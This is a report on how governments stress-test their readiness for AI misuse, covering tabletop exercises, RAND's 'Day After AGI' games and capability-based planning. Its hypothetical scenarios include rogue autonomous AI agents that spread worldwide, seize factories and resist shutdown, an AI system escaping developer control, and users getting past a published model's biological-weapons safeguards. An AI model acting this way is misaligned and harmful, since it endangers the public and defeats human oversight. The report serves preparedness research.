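# Stress-Testing Government Readiness for AI Misuse: Simulations, Exercises and Expert Estimates

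## What a stress test of government response is

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. The officials learned that criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by their own government, to launch cyberattacks at scale, and had to decide how to respond.

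Governments and research institutes hold exercises like these to learn, before a real attack, what would keep a government from responding well. A stress test is a stricter kind of exercise. It sets an adverse scenario against the people, money, equipment and legal powers that an organisation actually has, and looks for the point where they would no longer be enough. Bank supervisors use the term, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also applies it to computer security. ENISA's *Putting EU resilience to the test*, which introduces a handbook for national authorities, describes a cyber stress test as a check on whether an individual organisation could withstand a serious incident, recover from it and keep critical services running. ENISA considers the method lightweight and not yet widely applied. Many exercises have looser aims, such as teaching officials their roles or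 introducing them to the people they would have to call. These aims are useful, but an exercise can achieve them without testing whether the response would fail.

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person, group or state to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates it from malfunctions, in which the system itself fails or behaves unexpectedly, and from systemic risks, which arise from wide deployment across society and the economy. One case can fall into more than one category. Exercises on misuse mostly cover cyber and biological attacks. AI's contribution to such an attack is called uplift, which is how much access to the model improves a person's ability to do the harmful task.

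The response depends heavily on who controls that model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and close an account. It can do neither with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and keep. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. A response that relies on a developer's cooperation may therefore not work for long.

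### The steps of a response

A government's response to an attack has five steps: detecting the attack, attributing it, deciding what to do, acting, and recovering. Real responses do not follow that order. For example, engineers may shut down a network long before anyone knows who broke into it. Separating the steps is useful mainly because each faces different shortages.

Private organisations hold much of the information needed to detect an attack. A hospital might find that it can no longer open its files while an AI developer notices an account making odd requests, and neither may know what the other has seen. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer sees the requests. A biological attack may first appear as patients with a seemingly natural illness, so detection also requires laboratory staff with time to examine cases more closely.

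Attribution means establishing who is behind the attack and by what route it came. Specialists and time are both short at this stage. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games run by RAND, a US research organisation. Players acted as government policymakers while China exploited American anger about AI, first through information campaigns and later through physical attacks. They had trouble telling protest, foreign influence and intrusion apart, and struggled to attribute anything in time for the answer to be useful. The delay matters because who responds often depends on who is behind the attack. The police deal with a criminal gang, while a foreign state brings in diplomats and perhaps the armed forces.

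To make the decision itself, officials need legal authority and agreement about who holds it, and both are scarce. It may be unclear, for example, whether a minister can order a company to switch off a model, or when a run of attacks becomes a national crisis. Officials can settle some of these questions beforehand in a playbook, a plan that sets out who does what in a given kind of crisis. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, has been developing one for security incidents that involve AI systems. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency ran two exercises and used the second to test a draft of the playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure organizations that were adopting AI in their operations.

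Action takes staff, equipment and money. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to rate how well a country could cope with AI-related attacks, and its suggested indicators give a fair picture of what a response needs. For cyberattacks, they include the supply of cybersecurity professionals and the rate at which organisations install security fixes. For chemical and biological attacks, they include specialists, trained responders and medics, and stockpiles of medical countermeasures.

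Recovery means restoring services and repairing whatever let the attacker in. It takes money, time and further work from staff who have already worked through the emergency. Exercises are less suited to observing recovery than any other step. RAND's games lasted two hours each, which is too short to include a month of rebuilding computer systems.

A capability is something a government must be able to do, such as tracing an attack to its source. Capacity is how much of that capability it has, in people, money, equipment and legal authority. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (HSEEP, 2020), the exercise doctrine of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), combines the two in a "capability target", which specifies a task, a size and a time. FEMA's example is a blank form for chemical spills, in which a local government fills in how many release sites it must be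 able to contain and how soon. A cyber version might be to restore the control systems of three power stations within 24 hours. A country with one excellent team of engineers has the capability, but might restore only one station in that time. AI misuse probably strains capacity more than capability, because automation lets one attacker target many victims at once.

### Kinds of exercise

HSEEP divides exercises into discussion-based ones, in which participants talk about what they would do, and operations-based ones, in which they do at least some of it. Evaluators record what participants say in the first kind and what they do in the second. If an official at a tabletop exercise says she would call in the military's cyber unit, the evaluators learn that she believes the unit would come, but they learn nothing about the unit itself.

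The table sets out the seven types in the doctrine, from the simplest to the most demanding, with the main limits of each.

| Exercise | What happens | What observers can see | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Presenters explain plans, powers and procedures | Whether people know the plan | Whether anyone could carry it out |
| Workshop | Participants write something together, such as a procedure or a mutual aid agreement | Where agencies disagree about duties | How the document fares in an emergency |
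| Tabletop exercise | A facilitator presents a scenario and players talk through the problems | Gaps in plans, disputes over who decides | How long the work takes, and whether staff can do it |
| Game | Teams, often in competition, make decisions under set rules | How choices play out, and which decisions matter most | Real resources, since players use none |
| Drill | One organisation carries out one function | Speed and accuracy against a fixed standard | Coordination with anyone else |
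| Functional exercise | Managers and command staff handle a stream of events in real time | Command and communication under pressure | Whether people and equipment would arrive, since their movement is usually simulated |
| Full-scale exercise | Several agencies mobilise real people and equipment | Most of the response at once, including what it uses up | A crisis that lasts for weeks |

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players, often on opposing sides, make decisions that change what happens next. It is a game in HSEEP's sense. "Live drill" is a convenient name for any exercise in which real staff carry out real procedures, including both drills and full-scale exercises.

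Organisers do not use these labels consistently, so it is safer to ask what the participants did than to rely on the name. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, reported on an event at which members of the US Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. The headline uses "war game" and the summary beneath it uses "tabletop exercise". The official definitions also overlap somewhat. In the basic tabletop described in FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, the scenario stays fixed while players discuss it. In the advanced kind, new messages change the scenario and the players' decisions affect what happens next, which makes it close to a game.

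NATO's annual Cyber Coalition exercise is also hard to classify, because the defenders do real technical work on simulated systems. According to The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026), some 1,800 soldiers and civilians from 34 countries spent seven days defending digital versions of their own countries against a team of NATO hackers. One of Ireland's two teams lost control of its simulated power grid for 10 or 15 minutes before regaining it. A discussion could not have produced that figure, but the exercise doesn't show whether a team would recover the real grid, with its older equipment and its night shift, as quickly.

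Every type of exercise is supposed to end in an after-action report, a written account of what the exercise showed and what should change. FEMA wants each proposed change to have an owner and a deadline. In a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026), FEMA estimated that 253 state, local and tribal governments would spend 14,458 working hours a year submitting 471 responses on its exercise forms, or roughly 31 hours per response. Some FEMA grants require the information, so a government may file a report for reasons that have little to do with learning from it.

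How far to trust such a report depends on the exercise's reliability and validity. An exercise is reliable if repeating it, or having a second evaluator rate it, gives the same result. It is valid if the result matches what happens in a real crisis. An exercise can be reliable without being valid. For example, FEMA advises facilitators to remind tabletop players that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment", which helps people speak freely, but real ministers make decisions expecting blame. Ten cabinets might therefore all act promptly in the same exercise, making the result reliable, and all hesitate in a real attack.

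### Four approaches

Some researchers simulate a crisis with decision-makers. They reason that responses often fail at the top, where people with partial information and overlapping powers have to agree quickly, and that the way to find those failures is to watch such people work through a simulated crisis together. RAND has done the most visible work of this kind on AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts, all based on a single scenario about AI and new biological threats.

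Others prefer to start from capabilities and check them across many scenarios. Any one scenario may be the wrong one, but the ability to trace an attack or treat mass casualties is useful in most. FEMA calls this capabilities-based planning, and its definition includes the need to choose between priorities on a limited budget. Gandhi and colleagues' framework takes this approach. When they tried it on Australia, they could collect indicators of the country's strengths and gaps, but they could not easily judge whether it was resilient enough because there was no agreed standard of adequate resilience.

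Those who argue for measuring performance mostly have an operational outlook and distrust both discussion and inventories. West and Gologorsky (2026), in *Train as you fight*, argue that checklists and response plans leave blind spots that only realistic, military-style exercises will expose. On this view, the useful evidence is how long staff take to do the job or how often they make errors. Such exercises are expensive, and each can measure only a narrow part of a response.

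A fourth group asks experts for numbers. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining judgments, often probabilities, from specialists. Some studies add superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. A treasury needs such estimates to decide how much to spend preparing for an attack that has never happened, because nobody has been able to observe the response to one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes a related argument for structured risk analysis in general, which engineers already use in nuclear safety and flight control but AI risk assessors have been slow to adopt. Part of the input can come from uplift studies, which are experiments that compare how well people perform a task with and without an AI system. The rest is judgment, which can be biased. An estimate is optimistic if it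 made the situation look safer, or the government readier, than it proved to be, and pessimistic if it erred the other way.

These approaches can work together. FEMA recommends a series of increasingly complex exercises tied to the same priorities. For example, officials could use expert estimates to choose a scenario, a tabletop exercise could reveal that two agencies both think they are in charge, and a drill could time the handover once that is settled. The disagreement is over which evidence deserves the most weight, and it depends on factual questions. Can an afternoon's discussion reveal a shortage of money and staff, or only confusion about roles? Would a different group of officials, given the same scenario, produce the same findings? Do experts tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic? Did past exercises identify the failures that later occurred? The AI-assisted cyberattacks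 of autumn 2026 have added new evidence on this last question.

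## The case for simulated crises with decision-makers

The RAND researchers who run simulated crises start from the claim that national security leaders rarely get to choose their priorities (Chorev and Predd, 2025, *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*). George W. Bush's administration planned to reduce the country's global commitments until the attacks of 11 September 2001 reversed the plan. Barack Obama was trying to pull the United States out of the Middle East when revolutions across the Arab world drew him back in. The Biden administration wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow to concentrate on China, and then Russia invaded Ukraine. In Chorev and Predd's account, officials could see many of the forces behind these events but mostly hadn't planned for the hardest forms they might take, and had to rework their strategies in a hurry.

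They expect AI to cause even greater disruption. Much of RAND's work here concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though researchers dispute the definition. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI's effects could be so large, and are so hard to specify in advance, that the US government will probably develop policy more by responding to crises and incidents than by planning ahead. It applies the same reasoning to advanced AI that falls short of AGI.

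Officials can still prepare for the response. Smith and colleagues ask what judgments players try to make during a crisis, what information they want for those judgments, what capabilities they wish they had, and what playbooks someone should already have written. Each answer identifies work that a government could start before a crisis, such as studying an unsettled question or drafting a missing plan.

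If governments mostly act when a crisis forces them to, it isn't clear why they would pay in advance for the tools that an exercise shows they lack. Yet RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* argues that the tools and plans for a crisis must exist long before it arrives. Part of its answer is to look for "no regret" investments, which would benefit a society whether or not the feared event occurs. Backup systems for a power grid are a plausible example, since grids also fail in storms. A contingency plan also requires much less from a legislature than a new law does.

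The three presidencies are weaker evidence than they seem, because all three are cases in which events overturned a plan, and there is no count of the plans that survived. AI misuse may also never arrive as a single shock. Cyberattacks could instead become more frequent from month to month, leaving no obvious day to convene the cabinet. But rehearsal is still worthwhile if there is a fair chance that one serious AI incident will reach a cabinet in the next few years, because it takes only two hours of the members' time to find out what they would ask for.

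Smith and colleagues argue that the preparation should take the form of a game because games suit problems whose important factors, and the relationships between them, are still unclear. An analyst who already knows what matters can build a model or commission a study, but when nobody knows, it can help to give experienced people a concrete case and see which questions they get stuck on.

### From nuclear weapons to AI

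RAND developed its "Day After" method in the early 1990s, in a project for the US Air Force on the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises, which dealt with the collapse of central control over the Soviet arsenal, a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East, a nuclear attack on South Korea, and a nuclear war in South Asia. 239 people took part in at least one, including military officers, congressional staff, defence consultants and a few journalists.

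Teams of 6 to 12 people acted as presidential advisers and wrote the president a decision memo at each of three steps. The first step was "the day of" a critical change in the nuclear situation. The second was "the day after", when someone had used a nuclear weapon. The third was "the day before", set months or years earlier, when the team had to propose policies that would make the crisis less likely or limit the damage.

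Millot and colleagues chose a fixed scenario after rejecting several other methods. A literature review would have covered only the small part of the policy community that publishes. Interviews would have taken too long. They had no way to draw a random sample for a questionnaire, and they worried that results in percentages would look more precise than they were. Another option was a two-sided game, with one team playing the United States and another playing a new nuclear power. In such a game each side's moves change what the other faces, so two runs can go in different directions, making it hard to compare players' strategies. Running the game would also have kept the researchers too busy to watch. A fixed scenario avoids both problems, but the players don't face an opponent who can surprise them.

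The project aimed to learn what people in Washington thought. For example, most participants were inclined to stay out of the Soviet and South Asian crises, where they saw no immediate threat to vital American interests. In the Middle Eastern and Korean crises, the dominant view favoured military action, preferably without nuclear weapons. Millot and colleagues said such findings had no statistical relevance, but believed they had identified the schools of thought that would dominate the coming debate.

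Two years later RAND applied the method to computer networks. The Pentagon had set up a board on information warfare in January 1995 and wanted help defining the problem. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) describe in *Strategic Information Warfare* an exercise they ran six times between January and June 1995, revising it as they went. The scenario was set around 2000, with Iran threatening Saudi Arabia. As the United States prepared to respond, critical information and communication systems failed at home and abroad, apparently attacked by both foreigners and domestic groups opposed to intervention.

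Some of the issues the participants discussed have come up again in AI exercises since. They saw that the government might not know that an attack was under way, who was behind it, or whether it was a crime or an act of war. They wanted one office close to the president to lead the response, and they wanted the federal government to assess the country's vulnerabilities. They also liked the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a protected core of systems, procedures and laws that would keep the country functioning through an attack, although they were unsure how to build it.

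Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) report in *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* that participants also came to take the threat far more seriously the more they learned and argued about it. The exercise may have taught them something true, or spending hours in a scenario where the attack succeeds may by itself have made such an attack seem more likely. A change of opinion during the session can't separate these explanations. Molander and colleagues themselves called the threat largely hypothetical and thought that commercial developers might fix many of the weaknesses on their own.

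The current series, "Day After AGI", uses the same basic design. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) was its first published report. In its scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company says it has already done so and asks Washington for support. By October 2025, according to Rich Girven of RAND, his team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, equivalent to about 13 people playing for two hours per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. Shamir and colleagues also used the method in their exercises with European officials.

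The purpose of these exercises has changed somewhat since 1993. Millot and colleagues wanted to map opinion, and participants' own views are good evidence for that. Today's researchers also want to know what the government would need in a crisis. How well participants can judge this depends on how much they know about the agencies and systems involved.

### How a session runs

A session lasts two hours and has ten to sixteen players. The researchers invite them for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge, and ask for no preparation. Smith and colleagues chose this light format because the effects of advanced AI are so uncertain that they would rather hear from many groups with different backgrounds than study one group at length.

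In the usual version, the players form the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of cabinet-level officials who prepare national security decisions for the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Each player takes a post, such as Secretary of the Treasury, and is expected to keep that department's interests in mind. Players don't have to imitate the person who holds the job or stick rigidly to the department's position.

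The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future because AI is improving quickly and the researchers want to know what a crisis might look like soon. Players should assume that politics, technology and known security weaknesses are much as they are today, except where the scenario changes them, so they can draw on what they know about current laws and agencies. Scenarios set this close to the present go out of date quickly. The one below begins in late 2025 or early 2026, which has already passed.

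In the first turn, a subject expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis, and they can ask the expert to clarify what has happened. The facilitator then takes them through what the government should be trying to achieve, the courses of action their fictional staffs have prepared, and the likely consequences of each. Finally, the players try to agree on a recommendation to the president.

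By the second turn, the crisis has usually got worse, though sometimes it has just gone in a direction nobody expected. The expert gives another briefing and the discussion starts again. The two briefings leave the players less than an hour to deliberate on each turn. At the end, the facilitator asks them to look back at their first decisions given what they now know.

In some sessions the players then work backwards from the crisis to what someone could have done to prevent it or soften its effects. RAND calls this backcasting. It is the old "day before" step, which every team in the nuclear exercises had to complete. Making it optional saves time but gives less attention to prevention, which many of the players in 1993 had decided was the most important part of the problem.

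A notetaker records the discussion throughout, including both what players ask for and what their arguments imply they would need. Suppose that two players spend ten minutes arguing about whether a power company would obey an order to disconnect. Neither has asked for anything, but the notetaker could reasonably record that the government needs a clear arrangement with power companies. RAND analysts who watched the sessions later compare the notes from every run of the scenario and sort what they find into three groups:

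- Key issues are the judgments on which the players' recommendations depended. They often show up as disagreements. Each one suggests something for analysts or intelligence agencies to find out in advance.
- Capabilities are things that players wanted to be able to do and thought the government could not do, or could not do well enough.
- Playbooks are the plans that players wished they had.

One concern can appear in all three groups, so the lists contain fewer separate findings than their length suggests. For example, players in the sessions described below wanted to know which machines the government could shut down without shutting down everything. The analysts recorded that question as a key issue, the power to carry out a targeted shutdown as a capability, and the plan for doing it without catastrophic effects on the public as a playbook.

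### The Robot Insurgency scenario

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with a different mix of officials and analysts each time. The scenario ends with an AI that nobody controls, so it is only partly about misuse. But the players don't know that in the first turn, when they face a large cyberattack that might have come from a state, a terrorist group or an AI acting alone. A government facing real misuse could easily be in the same position.

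When the committee first meets, the attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It has struck cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical things), including autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and the equipment that runs water and power supplies. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world but doesn't identify the attacker.

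All four groups argued about who was responsible, and their preferred responses depended heavily on the answer. Players who suspected China considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would stop Beijing from using the confusion to move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were to blame, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI system was acting on its own, players thought Washington and Beijing would have to work together quickly to lock down networks before it spread further.

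Smith and colleagues describe these responses as mutually incompatible. The first conflicts most sharply with the other two, because a government can't easily mobilise forces against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking China to help secure the world's computer networks. The responses to terrorists and to a rogue AI have more in common, since both call for Chinese help, though they differ in how soon they would need it. So the committee's most urgent task may be to find out whether China was responsible. It could change course once it knew that, even if it still couldn't identify the attacker.

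In every session, the players worried about further attacks in the coming days and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive action and disruptive preventive measures. A committee in this position has equally strong reasons to wait until it knows who the attacker is and to act before the next attack.

The players disagreed about who was responsible, so they looked for actions that would make sense whoever it was. They found three kinds of these "no-regret" options, as they called them. The government could strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems. It could also isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and prepare plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

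The label is a little generous, because some of these steps could still be damaging mistakes even though they don't depend on knowing the attacker. Isolating a data centre cuts off everyone who relies on it, which might include hospitals or banks. The players knew this and asked for better estimates of how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society.

Shutting systems down was the hardest practical problem. Players in all four sessions wanted to switch off potentially infected systems and disconnect critical infrastructure before the attack reached it, but they thought the government was badly equipped to do so. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors. Private companies own most of the relevant machines, and many of the robots may have come from abroad, so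 foreign manufacturers would also have to cooperate. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, because an attacker who controlled the software could ignore a command to stop. In two sessions that included backcasting, other players raised concerns about what such switches would mean for security and civil rights.

In 1995, by contrast, most participants had doubted that shutting down infrastructure would help as a defence, and some doubted that it was possible. The different scenarios probably explain much of the difference. The main harm from a failing phone network is the loss of service, which a shutdown makes worse, whereas a hijacked car or drone is dangerous while it is running. This is a reason to be careful about drawing general lessons on shutdowns from either exercise.

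In the second turn, one week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking control of factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. Players in every session looked for ways to counterattack, from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. They also agreed they would need China's help, and wished the two governments already had a private channel for discussing this kind of threat, but they also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the emergency.

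The groups agreed less about the public's role. In both of the groups that discussed it at length, some players wanted to enlist civilians in a kind of civil defence, which might include destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. Neither group settled the matter, but both thought the government should have a communication plan ready.

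Across the two turns, the players' most important requests were for rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, infrastructure that could survive an attack, and a detailed response plan. Rapid analysis would help the government trace an attack and tell whether it was deliberate or accidental. Players were unsure who should do this analysis. Most people with the right skills work at AI companies, and much of the necessary information belongs to the owners of the affected networks. Some players favoured building a team inside the government, while others preferred a standing arrangement with the companies.

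The players' request for better attribution was to be expected, because the scenario withholds the attacker's identity and lists how to respond to that uncertainty among the first turn's decisions. What they would have done with better attribution is more informative, because the design did not guarantee what they found. They showed that a wrong answer about China could send the government in nearly the opposite direction from the one it needed, and they identified some useful work it could do while the attacker was still unknown.

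### What RAND claims for the method

Girven describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. Smith and colleagues chose a scenario in which rogue AI agents attack Los Angeles because people often discuss AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control as major risks, and because preparing for one might help with the other. They don't argue that such an attack will happen or estimate its probability. They present their results as an initial view of the issues and say that their list of capabilities is not exhaustive.

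The paper usually reports whether a point came up in all four sessions or only some of them, but that count doesn't measure the point's importance. Because the sessions were meant to explore the problem, a good objection raised in one of them can matter more than a point on which all four agreed. For example, participants in only one session pointed out that a rogue AI as capable as the one in the scenario would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications, so officials would need some other secure way to talk to each other. The other groups were making plans that required a lot of coordination with companies and foreign governments. If the objection is right, it affects their plans too.

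However, players in these sessions could ask for attribution, backup systems and a channel to Beijing without having to choose between them, so their requests don't show which they would prioritize. The after-action findings also don't show that any of these would have changed the outcome, since the players never had the chance to use them.

RAND makes other, stronger claims about the exercises. Girven writes that they are building evidence on how people reason under deep uncertainty, including how the quality of their decisions changes as technology speeds up. RAND also promotes the games as a way for participants to get better at making decisions in a crisis. Both claims are plausible, but they need more evidence than the claim that an exercise can uncover useful questions. Judging whether decisions got better or worse requires a standard for a good decision, and the Robot Insurgency report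 records what players recommended without scoring it. Showing that players improved would require comparing them before and after, or with similar officials who had not taken part.

Smith and colleagues propose using future runs to learn more about the capabilities themselves. They could let players analyse and attribute the attack quickly, set the scenario in a country that had already invested in protecting its infrastructure, or give players a finished playbook to criticise. If a group knew within hours that China was not responsible but still spent its time preparing for a war in the Taiwan Strait, faster attribution would look much less valuable than the first four groups believed.

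## The case for checking capabilities across many scenarios

All four groups in the Robot Insurgency sessions faced the same attack. Their requests are good evidence of what officials would want in that crisis, but they don't show which of those things would help in a different one. Physical off switches for robots would do nothing against a new pathogen, whereas deciding in advance which department is in charge would help with both. Some planners think a government should find out which capabilities help in many crises before it spends money, by checking one list of capabilities against many different scenarios.

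The complaint about relying on one vivid scenario applies better to a single exercise than to RAND's series, which covers several scenarios. But a series of exercises produces separate reports, and someone still has to work out which requests recur across them.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for checking capabilities across many AI scenarios in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They call the usual approach "predict-then-act", in which a government ranks threats by likelihood and impact, then prepares for the ones at the top. They object that expert forecasts of AI progress differ by orders of magnitude, and that even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen as planners described it. Britain, for example, prepared for influenza and then faced COVID-19. Their alternative comes from research on decisions under deep uncertainty, where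 people can't agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. Planners then look for choices that do acceptably well across many futures, rather than the one that does best in the most likely future. Planners already use such methods in US defence and Dutch flood protection.

### Two national precedents

In December 2003 the US president ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set a national standard of preparedness for terrorist attacks, natural disasters and other emergencies. A White House council wrote 15 planning scenarios, including a nuclear explosion, an anthrax release, an influenza pandemic, a hurricane and a major cyberattack. The department listed nearly 4,800 tasks that these events would require, then identified the capabilities needed to perform the most important ones.

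The Department of Homeland Security's *Target Capabilities List* (2007) has 37 entries, from laboratory testing to managing large numbers of deaths. Each entry has measures of success. For example, authorities should notify the people affected within 15 minutes of ordering them to shelter indoors, and should complete an evacuation within 72 hours if they had advance warning.

Twelve of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security defended the imbalance by arguing that the country had less experience of terrorist attacks than of natural disasters. Mengesha and colleagues think the list favoured terrorism at the expense of other threats.

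GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005) suggests that the skew was smaller than one would expect from the scenarios. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, examined the 36 capabilities in an earlier version and found that 30 applied to every kind of emergency. Five of the six that applied only to terrorism were about preventing attacks. Department officials told GAO that about 80% of the necessary tasks would come up in any scenario. One expert described the response at the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 as five familiar jobs at once: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control.

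This is encouraging for capability-based planning, because a lopsided set of scenarios still produced a mostly general list of capabilities. The result may not fully apply to AI. Bombs and earthquakes both injure people and destroy buildings, so they need many of the same responders. An attack that runs on rented computers may require something that no earthquake scenario would reveal, such as the power to make a company cut off a customer. The count of capabilities also doesn't show how the money was spent, and state and local officials complained to GAO that federal grants focused too heavily on terrorism.

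Britain has a similar exercise, the National Capabilities Assessment, which covers 23 response capabilities. The Cabinet Office explains in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) that the assessment measures the government's preparedness against "reasonable worst-case scenarios", the worst plausible form of each risk. In 2026, for the first time, a dedicated red team challenged its conclusions. The assessment is internal. The Cabinet Office says it is acting on "systemic findings" but doesn't list them, so outsiders can't tell which capabilities fell short.

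According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), ministers can't predict exactly how a risk will unfold, so they prepare general capabilities for consequences that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services.

How far this covers AI misuse is less clear. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that the 2025 risk register refers to AI as a chronic risk, the government's term for threats that cause damage gradually, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues argue that this leaves sudden AI crises without a proper place in the register. The gap is probably narrower for misuse than for loss of control, since the 2026 register covers cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI-assisted attacks would fall under that heading. Capabilities aimed at the AI itself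 are the most likely to be missing.

The register also describes a single worst case for each risk. The Cabinet Office is reviewing the method behind it, partly to consider several scenarios per risk, and plans to apply the lessons from 2027. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, an earlier review of the same method, recommended building scenarios to explore uncertainty and find the plans a government would least regret.

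### Three AI emergencies on paper

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, made an early attempt to find the US government's gaps. Their exercise had no players. They wrote three scenarios and reasoned through how federal agencies might detect each threat and what they could do about it:

- A company loses control of an AI system that is accelerating its own development.
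- A foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model, the learned numbers that anyone needs to run a copy.
- A company publishes a model's weights, and users find a cheap way around the safeguards that stopped it from helping with biological weapons.

Wasil and colleagues found gaps at three points. The executive order then in force required developers to report the results of safety tests, but a company whose staff noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal test would not have had to tell anyone. If a junior official did hear about it, they might not know whom to alert, and a senior official might not see why it mattered. Once a model's weights had been stolen or published, the government would have few options left, so Wasil and colleagues concentrated on prevention in those scenarios. Their ten recommendations include regular interviews with AI companies' staff, a hotline with trained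 operators, inspectors based inside the companies, and an emergency preparedness office.

Staff interviews could give early warning of both the runaway system and the biological weapons model. Capability planners hope to find this kind of overlap, but three scenarios are few, and these are not independent. The theft scenario reuses the AI system, developer and political background of the loss-of-control scenario, so some of the overlap comes from their shared setup.

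Mengesha and colleagues say this work covers one class of threat in depth and doesn't address the others, which is unfair to a paper that covers three classes. Their general objection to hand-picked scenarios is stronger, because without a stated rule for choosing scenarios, a reader can't easily tell what the writers left out.

### Building the matrix

Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper during the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, a summer research programme. Their method pairs every scenario in a library with every capability on a list and rates each pair.

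The library has four classes of scenario: loss of control over an AI, concentration of power through AI, AI-enabled biological threats, and AI-enabled cyber threats. For each class, the team picked three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations of answers. For cyber threats, the questions are whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many people have the AI, and whether it acts alone or needs a person's approval. One combination might be criminals who release freely available AI agents to attack hospitals on their own. The opposite combination might be an intelligence agency whose closely held tool, used with human approval, spreads much further than intended. For biological threats, the team replaced the question about approval with one about whether the user has authority to use the AI for that purpose.

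If several scenarios fit one combination, the team chooses the most severe, regardless of likelihood. Four complete sets would contain 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the library's size as 28 in one place and 29 in another. For both biological and cyber threats, one question is whether the event is intentional, so half the scenarios in a complete set would be accidents. The matrix therefore covers much besides misuse.

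Each of the 65 capabilities pairs a function with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". This format requires planners to be specific, because "respond to an AI-enabled attack" doesn't count as a capability until they say what the government would do, and to what.

Raters then make five judgments about each capability in each scenario, and each scenario also has a severity rating.

| Rating | Question | Values |
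|---|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | 0 or 1 |
| Deployable (D) | Could a competent government put it to use in time, without specific preparation? | 0 or 1 |
| Necessary (N) | Would the response fail without it, because there is no realistic substitute? | 0 or 1 |
| Effectiveness (E) | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 negligible, 2 partial, 3 major |
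| Externalities (X) | How much harm would its use cause, beyond its cost in money and effort? | 1 low, 2 significant, 3 severe |
| Severity (S) | How bad is the scenario? | 1 national, 2 global catastrophe, 3 existential |

The three yes-or-no ratings work as gates. If a capability isn't applicable, the raters leave the rest of its ratings blank.

Timing affects most of the answers. Raters divide each scenario into moments and find the earliest one at which the need exists, a well-meaning government would know and agree that it should act, and the action could reach its target. They rate effectiveness, necessity and side effects at that moment. They rate deployability later, at the last moment before delay would make the capability less effective or more harmful. The later moment gives an improvising government as much time as it could reasonably have, so a capability that still fails on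 deployability probably needs advance work.

Raters also assume that any capability feeding into the one they are judging is absent, and that any capability that comes after it works. Someone rating the power to cut off computing would therefore assume that detection had gone badly and that recovery would go well. This lets raters judge capabilities one at a time, but nobody judges whether the whole chain would work.

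### Counting with two rules

The completed matrix doesn't rank anything until a planner chooses a rule. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability would help at least partly without severe side effects. For a capability $c$ and scenarios $s$, with the vertical bars meaning "the number of", it is

$$\text{No-regret}(c) = |\{s : A = 1,\ E \geq 2,\ X \leq 2\}|$$

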